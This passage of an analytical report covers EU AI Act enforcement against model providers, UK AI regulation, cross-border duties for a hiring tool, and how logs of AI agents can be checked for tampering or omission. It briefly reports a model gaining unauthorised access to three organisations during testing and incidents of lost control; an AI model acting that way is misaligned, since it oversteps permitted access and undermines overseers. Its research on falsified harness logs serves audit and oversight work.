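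A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding that the provider broke the law, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

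The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Companies that signed the Code of Practice need only keep their incident records for five years. A provider could therefore lawfully delete the records of an incident while the Commission could still fine the provider.

### The requests since August 2026

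The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some makers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including by physically protecting their infrastructure;
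- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, writing to those that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* also uses the figure of more than 30, but for the requests as a whole.

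On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not used this power, and according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The requests over the summer's incidents became public in October. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported an interview in which Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Several Chinese companies had also received requests, which the article calls binding. That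 is hard to reconcile with the title of the August letters, unless the Chinese companies received a different kind of request or the article used "binding" loosely.

According to Euronews, as summarised by Constantin, Anthropic, like OpenAI, had already volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. This helps explain why formal requests came next. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only if information gathered under Article 91 has proved insufficient, and volunteered documents do not meet that condition. An evaluation aimed at a systemic risk does not need this step, so the Commission could have started one sooner.

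In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report in Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission still did not have a complete list four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

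Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A request for information under Article 91 does not open proceedings, although some headlines in October had already described an EU investigation.

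The incidents happened when the duties already applied but before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore argue that the Commission can't punish conduct that ended before a penalty existed. The Commission's best answer would be to base any fine on later conduct, such as a risk assessment that was still inadequate in September or an incomplete reply in October.

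### Do the powers reach a model still in testing?

The dispute over reporting incidents from internal tests also affects what the AI Office can investigate and order. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research.

The objection rests on the Act's scope as well as the definitions in the previous section. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) explains that Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Brussels researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation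 built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Some of the powers also require a product, since a model must be on the market before it can be withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission's view that the duties start with pre-training has more support in Article 55 than the objection implies. The article requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its placing on the market or use. If the duty began only at release, providers could not address development risks until that stage was largely over. Recital 114 likewise refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle. The weakness in the Commission's reading is that Article 55 binds only "providers", a status that depends on placing a model on the market.

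The answer may differ for each power. OpenAI and Anthropic already have models on the EU market, so they are providers regardless of a particular test model's status. Under Article 91, the Commission may request any information it needs to assess whether a provider complies. How a company contained an unreleased model is relevant to whether its security and risk management work for the models it sells. The October and November requests therefore seem lawful even if the objection is right.

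An order to change how a company tests an unreleased model would be much easier to challenge. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab, who also spoke to Soares, suggested that regulators might require restrictions on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. He pointed out that market restrictions also have limits, because a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses another. Restricting internet access during tests would do more to prevent another break-in, but regulators could order this only if Article 93 covers models that are not yet on the market.

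The implementing regulation lets the Commission act before release through an interim measure that stops a model from being "made available on the market". But the Commission must first find a prima facie infringement, which depends on whether the duties apply before release, and an implementing regulation can't extend the scope of the Act it implements. If the Commission fines a company over an unreleased model, the Court of Justice may have to decide whether they do. Until then, the Commission has a stronger case when it relies on released models and on the commitments both companies made by signing the Code.

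### Thirty-six people

Just before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The figures of 36 and over 40 may refer to different dates or ways of counting.

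With either figure, the unit has little more than one person per company that received a request in August. Other staff can handle copyright, but reading the Model Reports, following up incidents and running any evaluation require technical skills. Employee-level access to a model is also of little use without staff who have those skills. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

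The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. It can choose them without an open call from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. According to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Experts must be independent of the providers, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with providers in at least the previous 12 months. These requirements could rule out some of the people who know the models best.

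The AI Office can also receive information it hasn't requested. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, in addition to the whistleblower tool and the channel for downstream providers. If the UK company's complaint about its supplier led the Commission to open proceedings, the company would have a right to comment before the Commission closed them. The regulation gives no such right to a novelist who complains about a missing training summary.

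The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of the three, because staff can reveal that a record is missing or misleading, which an inspector reading the company's documents might never notice. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, but that protection may do little for an engineer working in California under American employment law.

Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published in November. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend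 on companies' own declarations.

The Commission has some reason to move slowly on fines. It has had these powers for only four months, and a fine based on weak evidence could fail in court and weaken later cases. But that is a poor reason to put off evaluations, which punish nobody and would give the AI Office evidence that the company had not written itself. If the office lacks the staff to carry out an evaluation, sending more letters to OpenAI and Anthropic will not be an adequate substitute.

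## How does the UK approach differ, and what happens when both apply?

The AI Office has strong legal powers over model providers but few people who can test a model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, tests many of the most advanced models before release, but only if the companies agree. The UK has no general law on AI records. A British company must still follow the EU Act for anything it sells in the EU, so the maker of the screening tool will have to follow both sets of rules.

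### No AI bill from the government

By early December 2026, the UK had no AI act, and the government had not introduced a bill for one. On 18 November, MPs wrote in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". On 30 November, when another committee asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about a bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for a domestic law, but it hopes that the G20 countries will agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027.

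According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham wants developers to report incidents rapidly and wants independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, to check how developers manage risks. Providers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have already accepted similar commitments.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced AI bills in 2023 and 2025, but neither became law. In its first King's Speech, the Labour government elected in July 2024 promised "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not follow up with a bill.

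The closest thing to AI legislation now before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as hospitals, utilities and data centres. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the government would consider using the bill's regime to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported. The EU Act does not require anyone to report a near miss on its own, so British law could be stricter on this point. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents occur. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that regulations and consultation with industry would follow.

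### Five principles and many regulators

The UK's current approach dates from the Conservative government's March 2023 white paper. It set out five principles: AI should be safe and secure, it should be suitably open about how it works, it should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge harmful results. Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields, without a new law or a new AI regulator. The government left open the possibility of later requiring regulators by law to have regard to the principles, but Parliament never enacted such a duty.

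In May 2024 the Commons science committee judged the sector-by-sector approach right, as WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* records. But by September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had described the law as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The committee also objects that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

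Business Quarter reports that the government replied on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing regulators. However, the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, complains that no reply had appeared. The signatories may have agreed the text before the reply came out.

The five principles don't specify which records a company must keep. If the UK company also sells version 4.2.1 of its tool to an employer in Leeds, that employer has to work out which records to keep from data protection law, the Equality Act 2010 and, in some industries, a sector regulator's rules.

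### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. It requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, record how they process personal data, and assess the impact of high-risk processing before it starts. The data protection regulator, the ICO, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The equivalent percentage under the EU AI Act is 3% for most breaches by providers and deployers.

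The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved British law on automated decisions away from the EU's. Under the EU GDPR, an employer may reject applicants by fully automated means only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. EU data protection authorities have accepted that full automation might be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but an employer with 260 would find that hard to argue.

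Since February 2026, the employer in Leeds has had much more freedom to reject people automatically. It must inform them about the decision, let them put their case, and give them a way to obtain human review and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, such as health or religion. CVs often contain such data, for example in a line about a career break for illness, so the employer would need to make sure the tool ignored it.

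Under UK law, a decision is "solely" automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The ICO has long advised that reviewers need the authority and competence to change the outcome, and it has been revising its guidance to fit the 2025 Act. No British rule requires the log field that records what recruiter R-08 did, but the Leeds employer would want it, because without it the employer would find it hard to show that recruiters did more than accept the ranking.

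The applicant in Leeds has a weaker right to an explanation than the applicant in Germany. The UK has no equivalent of Article 86, which also covers decisions a person made with a system's help. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account.

The UK has nevertheless applied existing law to hiring tools several years before the EU Act will apply to them. In November 2024 the ICO published the results of audits of companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender or ethnicity from details such as a name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. The companies had agreed to be audited, so the findings may make the industry look better than it is.

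### Transparency records for government algorithms

Britain does have one documentation standard written specifically for algorithms. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect, or that deals directly with the public. The record starts with a short summary in plain language. A longer part covers:

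- who is responsible for the tool, and who supplied it;
- why the body uses it and how staff use the output;
- the technical design and the data;
- the risks, and any impact assessments.

The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024, and it also applies to many agencies that serve the public. Local councils may publish records but do not have to. The requirement is government policy and carries no fine.

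Departments were slow to publish. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. In autumn 2023, 32 of the public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey already used AI, and one department can run many tools. The register has grown since January 2025, but readers can't judge how complete it is without a list of the tools that belong there.

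Campaigners still criticise the public sector's adoption of AI. In September 2026, the Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* called it "opaque" and "unaccountable". This criticism covers procurement and partnerships with companies as well as published records, so it does not directly test the standard.

A German city council that uses the screening tool will have to register that use and assess its effects on fundamental rights, whereas Leeds City Council could use the same tool without publishing an algorithmic record. However, the German council's duties do not start until December 2027, and anyone can already read the British records that have been published.

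### Banks' models and the market for assurance

Some banks face much more demanding rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its model risk principles (SS1/23) since May 2024. They cover banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks should keep an inventory of their models, classify them by risk, document how they work, and have people independent of the developers validate them.

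The British principles define a model broadly enough to include an AI credit-scoring system. Their documentation requirements for such a system come close to the EU's technical file, and they add a review by validators, whereas the EU Act lets the provider assess its own system. However, the validators usually work for the same bank, and the principles exist to protect the bank's safety and soundness. A model could predict defaults well and still treat some customers unfairly.

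For the rest of the economy, the government hopes that companies will buy independent checks. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI systems, as steps towards professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

The roadmap noted that assessors often can't get the information they need. It did not give them a right to it, so the UK company could refuse to show an assessor its test reports. The employer in Leeds could make an assessment a condition of buying if it had enough bargaining power.

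### Testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing advanced models before release. But it can't compel a company to hand over a model and depends on the goodwill of the large developers.

MPs had already reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that companies are not required to disclose incidents to the institute, or to act on its assessment of a risk if they disagree with it. It recommends statutory powers over access, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a release.

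The European Commission can already compel providers to answer its questions and open their models to inspection, though so far it has mainly sent questions. The British institute has been the better source on what new models can do, but it relies on voluntary cooperation, which is little help when a regulator wants a company to produce an embarrassing document.

The British government may now be seeking legal powers of its own. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the October amendment to the cyber bill would give the government "very broad discretion to inspect AI companies", wherever they are, and to test their platforms. Telecompaper's account concentrates on learning from cyber incidents, which suggests a narrower purpose. Much would depend on the regulations that followed. A power to inspect a company after an incident would also differ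 from a duty on every developer to submit its models before release.

### Would a law cost Britain access to new models?

Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected such a duty on 6 December. He warned in a BBC interview that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites.

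British customers might be unable to buy a model, or the institute might lose its chance to test one early. EU experience gives some reason to doubt the first risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models in the EU despite the Act, and all three signed a Code that provides for outside testing. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Britain is a much smaller market, so a company would give up less by leaving it.

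The fear about early access is more plausible. Developers may share an unreleased model partly because the institute can't fine them for what it finds. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Those terms would give the government leverage once a company wanted to sell a model there, but much less while the model was still unreleased in a California laboratory.

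Ministers also worry about growth. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer described the UK as afraid of impeding growth and inclined to point to Europe as a place where regulation "has damaged innovation". The peer denied that regulation and growth were incompatible. The EU's high-risk rules are weak evidence of such damage because they have not started to apply. Companies could have held back in anticipation, but showing this would require separating that effect from those of the GDPR, energy prices and scarce investment.

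The EU's difficulties also support the British approach. The ICO could audit recruitment tools under existing laws while the EU's high-risk rules still lacked standards and authorities.

Critics respond that existing laws usually take effect after the harm has occurred. According to Computer Weekly, the human rights committee heard in November 2025 that a deregulatory approach would fail to deal with AI harms that can spread widely. For example, if an applicant to the Leeds employer establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the Equality Act requires the employer to prove that it did not discriminate. The employer might need the UK company's bias tests to do so, but no British AI law entitles it to them. The EU Act at least requires the provider to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks.

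For hiring tools, the EU's division of duties is therefore better as written, but that does not prove that the Act works in practice. Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's current approach was "fit for purpose".

### When the EU Act reaches a British company

Under Article 2, a company's location matters less than where it sells its system and where someone uses the output. The results for the screening tool would be:

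- **The UK company sells the tool to the German employer.** The Act applies to the company as a provider, even if it has no office in the EU.
- **An agency in London runs the tool and sends a ranking to a German client.** The Act applies to the agency as a deployer, because its client uses the output in the EU. It can apply to the tool's provider too, although recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there, which should help a provider that had no reason to expect this.
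- **The Leeds employer ranks applicants for its Berlin office.** The Act probably applies, because the hiring decision concerns a job in the EU and managers there are likely to use the ranking.
- **The Leeds employer considers someone living in Berlin for a job in Leeds.** The Act probably does not apply, because the employer uses the output in Britain.

The Act probably does not protect the last applicant, even though Article 2(1)(g) also lists affected people in the EU. The Act gives people rights against the providers and deployers it covers, and here it probably covers neither.

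Only a sale in the EU counts towards the exemption for older systems. If the company first sold its system in the UK in November 2027 and first sold it in Germany in January 2028, the high-risk rules would apply to the German sale.

Article 22 requires the company to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before selling the tool in Germany. The representative checks that the company has drawn up the technical file and the declaration of conformity, keeps copies of the file, and answers the authorities, who may contact it instead of the company. If it has reason to believe that the company is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the market surveillance authority why.

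Under Article 54, a British laboratory would similarly need a representative before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, unless the model was open-source and had no systemic risk.

Data protection law overlaps even more closely. If the UK company hosts the tool in Britain, the UK GDPR applies to its processing of the German applicants' CVs, while the German employer remains subject to the EU GDPR. The employer can send the CVs to Britain without extra safeguards because the European Commission recognises British data protection as adequate. The Commission renewed this recognition in December 2025 for six years, but could withdraw it if British law diverged too far from EU law.

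### Northern Ireland, assessors and standards

Northern Ireland follows many EU product laws under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps goods moving across the Irish border. The AI Act was not on the framework's list when the EU adopted it, and a new law of this kind can be added only if the UK agrees in a joint committee. EU medical device law does apply in Northern Ireland, but it doesn't by itself make the AI Act's logging rules apply there. A Belfast company that sells a hiring tool in Dublin must still follow the Act for that sale, because Dublin is in the EU.

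A UK qualification alone doesn't allow British assessors to act as notified bodies. Article 39 allows assessors from a non-EU country to do so if that country has a suitable agreement with the EU, but the 2020 UK-EU trade agreement doesn't provide for general mutual recognition of assessments. British assessment groups can use EU subsidiaries instead. BSI, for example, has a notified body for medical devices in the Netherlands. The screening tool isn't affected, because its provider may do the assessment itself.

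Recognition is easier in the other direction, because Britain accepts the EU's CE marking for many kinds of product. But Britain has no marking for hiring software, so the CE marking on the tool has no special legal effect in Leeds.

British experts can still comment on drafts of the technical standards and help write them, because BSI, the UK's national standards body, remains a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. They have less influence over the final text, because a 2022 EU regulation reserves formal decisions on standards requested by the Commission to national bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area.

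BSI also publishes European standards as British ones, so the companies in Leeds and Germany can work from the same text. Following that text creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only in the EU. A British tribunal could treat doing so as evidence of good practice but would not have to.

### Two employers, one set of records

The table assumes that the high-risk rules apply to the tool in Germany, that both employers are private companies, and that a recruiter reviews each ranking.

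| Record | EU, for the German employer | UK, for the Leeds employer | Can one document serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic log | Required by Article 12; kept for at least six months | No AI-specific duty; data protection law limits how long to keep it | Yes, in the same format, but with separate deletion dates |
| Technical file | Required by Annex IV; kept for ten years | No equivalent, though the ICO can demand information about data processing | Yes: the EU file covers what a British customer is likely to ask |
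| Instructions for use | Required by Article 13 | No AI-specific duty; the contract decides | Yes, with local contact details and legal notes |
| Data protection impact assessment | Required for high-risk processing | Required for high-risk processing | Partly: a common template, but each employer describes its own use |
| Bias tests | Part of the technical file | No general duty; useful in a discrimination claim | Partly: the method can be the same, but the applicants differ |
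| Record of human review | Shows that the employer followed the oversight instructions | Shows that a person had meaningful involvement | Yes, if it records what the recruiter examined |
| Notice to applicants | Notice of the high-risk system, plus GDPR information | Privacy information, plus notice of any solely automated decision | Partly: one core text with a section for each country |
| Explanation of a rejection | Required on request by Article 86, under its conditions | Access to personal data; more if the decision was solely automated | Yes, if written to the EU standard |
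| Public register | The provider registers the tool | No register for private employers | No British document needed |
| Incident report | Required by Article 73 for a serious incident | No general AI duty; some data breaches go to the ICO within 72 hours | Partly: the same facts, but different triggers and forms |

The company will probably build one version of the system, with the log and the technical file, because a separate UK version without them would save little. It can then offer the Leeds employer the same records, and might use them to win customers who worry about discrimination claims. It could not use a British data protection assessment as the EU technical file, because even a careful assessment would leave out most of what Annex IV requires.

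Deletion needs more attention. If the company applied Germany's retention settings to Leeds, the Leeds employer would still have to justify keeping personal data that no British AI law requires. If it applied a British setting that deleted logs after three months to Germany, the company and the German employer would be in breach. Each log entry therefore needs a field showing which country's rules apply, which the tool's sample entry did not have.

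Suppose the tool misread two-column CVs in both countries and this led to unlawful discrimination. The company would have to report the German cases to the market surveillance authority, but no general British duty would require it to report the Leeds cases as an AI incident. The German authority could not simply forward its file to a British regulator, because Article 78 allows it to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under suitable confidentiality arrangements. The employer in Leeds might first hear of the fault from the company, if their contract required the company to disclose it.

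## Can a log prove what an AI system did?

A German authority that investigates the screening tool will probably start with a log that the UK company's own software wrote. It has to check whether anyone altered the log afterwards, whether the log covers everything relevant that happened, and whether it contains the facts that a legal finding needs. Cryptography can largely settle whether anyone altered the log. Checking that the log is complete usually requires a record that somebody else wrote. Whether it contains the necessary facts depends on what the tool's designers decided to log long before anyone complained.

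### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a text, like the one the tool stores for each CV, and it changes if anyone alters the text. In a hash chain, each log entry also contains the previous entry's hash. The three entries below use invented four-character hashes, but real ones usually have 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
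|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-7714: 30% of CV not read | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | R-08 confirmed the rejection | 7c1e | b83a |
| 3 | Vacancy 931 closed | b83a | 2f90 |

The program calculates each entry's hash from its text and the previous hash together. Suppose that after a complaint someone at the company changes "30%" to "0%":

1. Entry 1 now gives the hash e405. Entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so a check of the chain fails there.
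2. To hide this, the person writes e405 into entry 2. That changes entry 2's own hash to 91d7, and the check now fails at entry 3.
3. The person writes 91d7 into entry 3, whose hash becomes 66ac. No entry follows it, so every link matches and the check succeeds.

The chain would therefore expose an intruder who could change only one entry, but the company controls the whole log and could hide a change by recomputing every hash in seconds. Digital signatures don't prevent this if the company also holds the signing key.

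The company can solve this problem by giving the latest hash to someone outside its control. If it had deposited 2f90 with a timestamping service on 1 March, the rewritten chain ending in 66ac would not match the deposit. A public log or a blockchain can serve the same purpose. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this on an artificial log of 10,000 events, making changes at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them, but missed changes to the final entry. It never detected a fork, in which the owner keeps two consistent versions and shows them to different people. With hashes deposited on a blockchain, the system detected every change.

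Cost is not much of an obstacle. The researchers estimated that making one deposit per 100 events on a cheap blockchain would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. They did not test ordinary timestamping services, which they think may be simpler and cheaper when both sides already trust the same service.

A deposit protects only entries made before it, so the company could still rewrite anything logged since the last one. Someone must also keep the original log, because nobody can reconstruct it from a hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore sets such systems the modest aim of letting investigators tell an unchanged record from one that no longer matches.

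Privacy law can require a company to delete old entries, which would normally break the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by chaining short records and storing the encrypted content separately. Each record holds a hash of the event's content and basic details such as the time and the name of the tool. The company can then destroy the decryption key and leave the chain intact. The researchers do not claim that this always satisfies the GDPR.

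### Events that never reached the log

None of these methods detects an event that the software never recorded, or recorded falsely from the start. If the tool had written "0% of CV not read" at 09:14, the chain would have protected the false figure just as well. Kainan and Hershman (2026) acknowledge the same limit for signatures in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog.

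*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI agent's log can pass an integrity check and still be false. AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web search or a code editor. The program that passes messages between an agent's language model and its tools, called a harness, usually also writes the log. The researchers made one harness write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs, but a second log, kept by a separate process outside the harness, exposed the false entries and omissions in every run.

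Logs also lose events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model. When the model made several calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal, but the logs still looked complete.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs and tested whether AI models and people could identify the altered versions. One model detected 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine logs. Another detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the genuine logs. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

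Comparing the harness's log with the outside log worked much better. In 84 later runs, with rules fixed in advance, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms. An earlier test exposed 109 of 115 alterations, but 37 of the 115 genuine logs also triggered an alarm until the researchers added exceptions to their rules. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever keeps the outside log is honest. To check that assumption, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched.

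The firm that supplies the screening tool's language model could be the independent source. If the UK company's log contained 260 requests for a vacancy and the supplier's records contained 275, the authority would know to ask about the other 15. The company's written agreement with the supplier would need to give it access to those records. The employer's recruitment software could also show whether any rejected applicant is missing from the tool's log.

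### Agents that delegate to other agents

A log is harder to keep complete when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the UK company adds an agent that asks a second agent to verify an applicant's qualifications, and the second agent queries an outside database. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a similar case in which the log contains the second agent's query but not the first agent's instruction. An investigator can see which agent acted but not who set the task. The paper also points out that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the log has no field for approvals, recording more events won't show whether anyone approved the query.

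*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources. Authority typically passes from a person to the organisation running the system, then to a main agent, its sub-agents and finally a tool. For each tool call, the log should show whose authority the agent used, for what task and within what limits. The reviewers found few documented systems that could reliably trace actions back to a person, keep them within the authority that person had delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

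*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no permission on record. The mail gateway's records show that the email left the firm. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim under its written policy. To support the claim, the firm would need a permission for every email and independent evidence that the agent sent no others. If a storage fault had destroyed the server's log, Zhao and colleagues would call the question undecidable, because a permission missing from the surviving records may still have existed.

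Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that a log written only by the party under audit can never support a claim that no violation occurred, because that party could have left one out. The proof is sound, but courts apply a lower standard. They regularly accept a company's own business records, and they need to be persuaded of a fact but don't have to rule out every possible omission. The proof matters most when the company has a reason to hide something.

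### Changing models and private machines

An investigator needs the same language model to repeat the tool's assessment of applicant A-7714. The logged version may be the one the UK company requested, even though the supplier's servers used another. Kainan and Hershman's log format has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, but both are optional.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, identify unannounced model updates as an obstacle to repeating an AI system's behaviour. They call for research into ways for a provider to attest which version was running. They also divide investigations by what the investigator can reach:

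- With the model's parameters and training data, an investigator can test whether the training caused the fault. The supplier is in this position.
- With logs and prompts but not the model's internals, an investigator can reconstruct events and rerun some components. The UK company is in this position.
- With only inputs and outputs, an investigator has to infer the cause from the system's behaviour, with less confidence. An outside expert working for the applicant would start here.

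The authority could use its legal powers to move from the third position towards the first. Speed also matters, because some evidence, such as the exact text in the model's context, may exist only briefly unless someone saves it.

An employer that runs an agent on its own server controls both the machine and the log. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a prototype that records agents' actions on a user's own computer. In a test, the prototype detected a change made directly to its database. But it records what an agent reports doing without checking the report, and an administrator with full control of the computer could stop it and rebuild the log. It also makes no entry when it blocks a forbidden action, so an investigator could not see that an agent had tried the action repeatedly. Specialised hardware or regular deposits with an outside party could make a rebuilt log detectable,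 but the prototype includes neither.

### What a legal finding needs

Even a complete and unaltered log may not answer a legal question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion of evidentiary adequacy for yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record can answer such a question only if it contains two things: labels that connect the events to the relevant legal categories, and the relationship between events on which the answer depends. Janssen applies this to four questions:

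| Question | What a simple action log lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The legal category of the data, and whether the destination was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had authority to intervene, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether the information sent came from the restricted source |
| Was delegated authority valid when an agent used it? | The scope of the authority, and when it began and ended |

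In the third case, one agent might read confidential documents about a merger while another sends a message to the firm's traders. Both actions are allowed, and a log of them does not show whether the message used information from the documents.

Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, because a record could have every label and link and still be false. The company's own software would also write the labels, so a court should not treat the label "not protected data" as settling a legal point. The criterion does not cover discrimination or fairness because they depend on patterns across many decisions.

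The criterion is close to true by definition, because a record cannot supply a fact it does not contain. Its practical importance depends on how often real logs lack such facts, and whether investigators can find them in emails, contracts or witness statements instead. Janssen has designed, but not yet run, an experiment in which three expert panels would answer the same questions, each with more detailed records than the last. If the panel with simple logs did as well on questions about relationships as the panel with full records, the criterion would be wrong or trivial.

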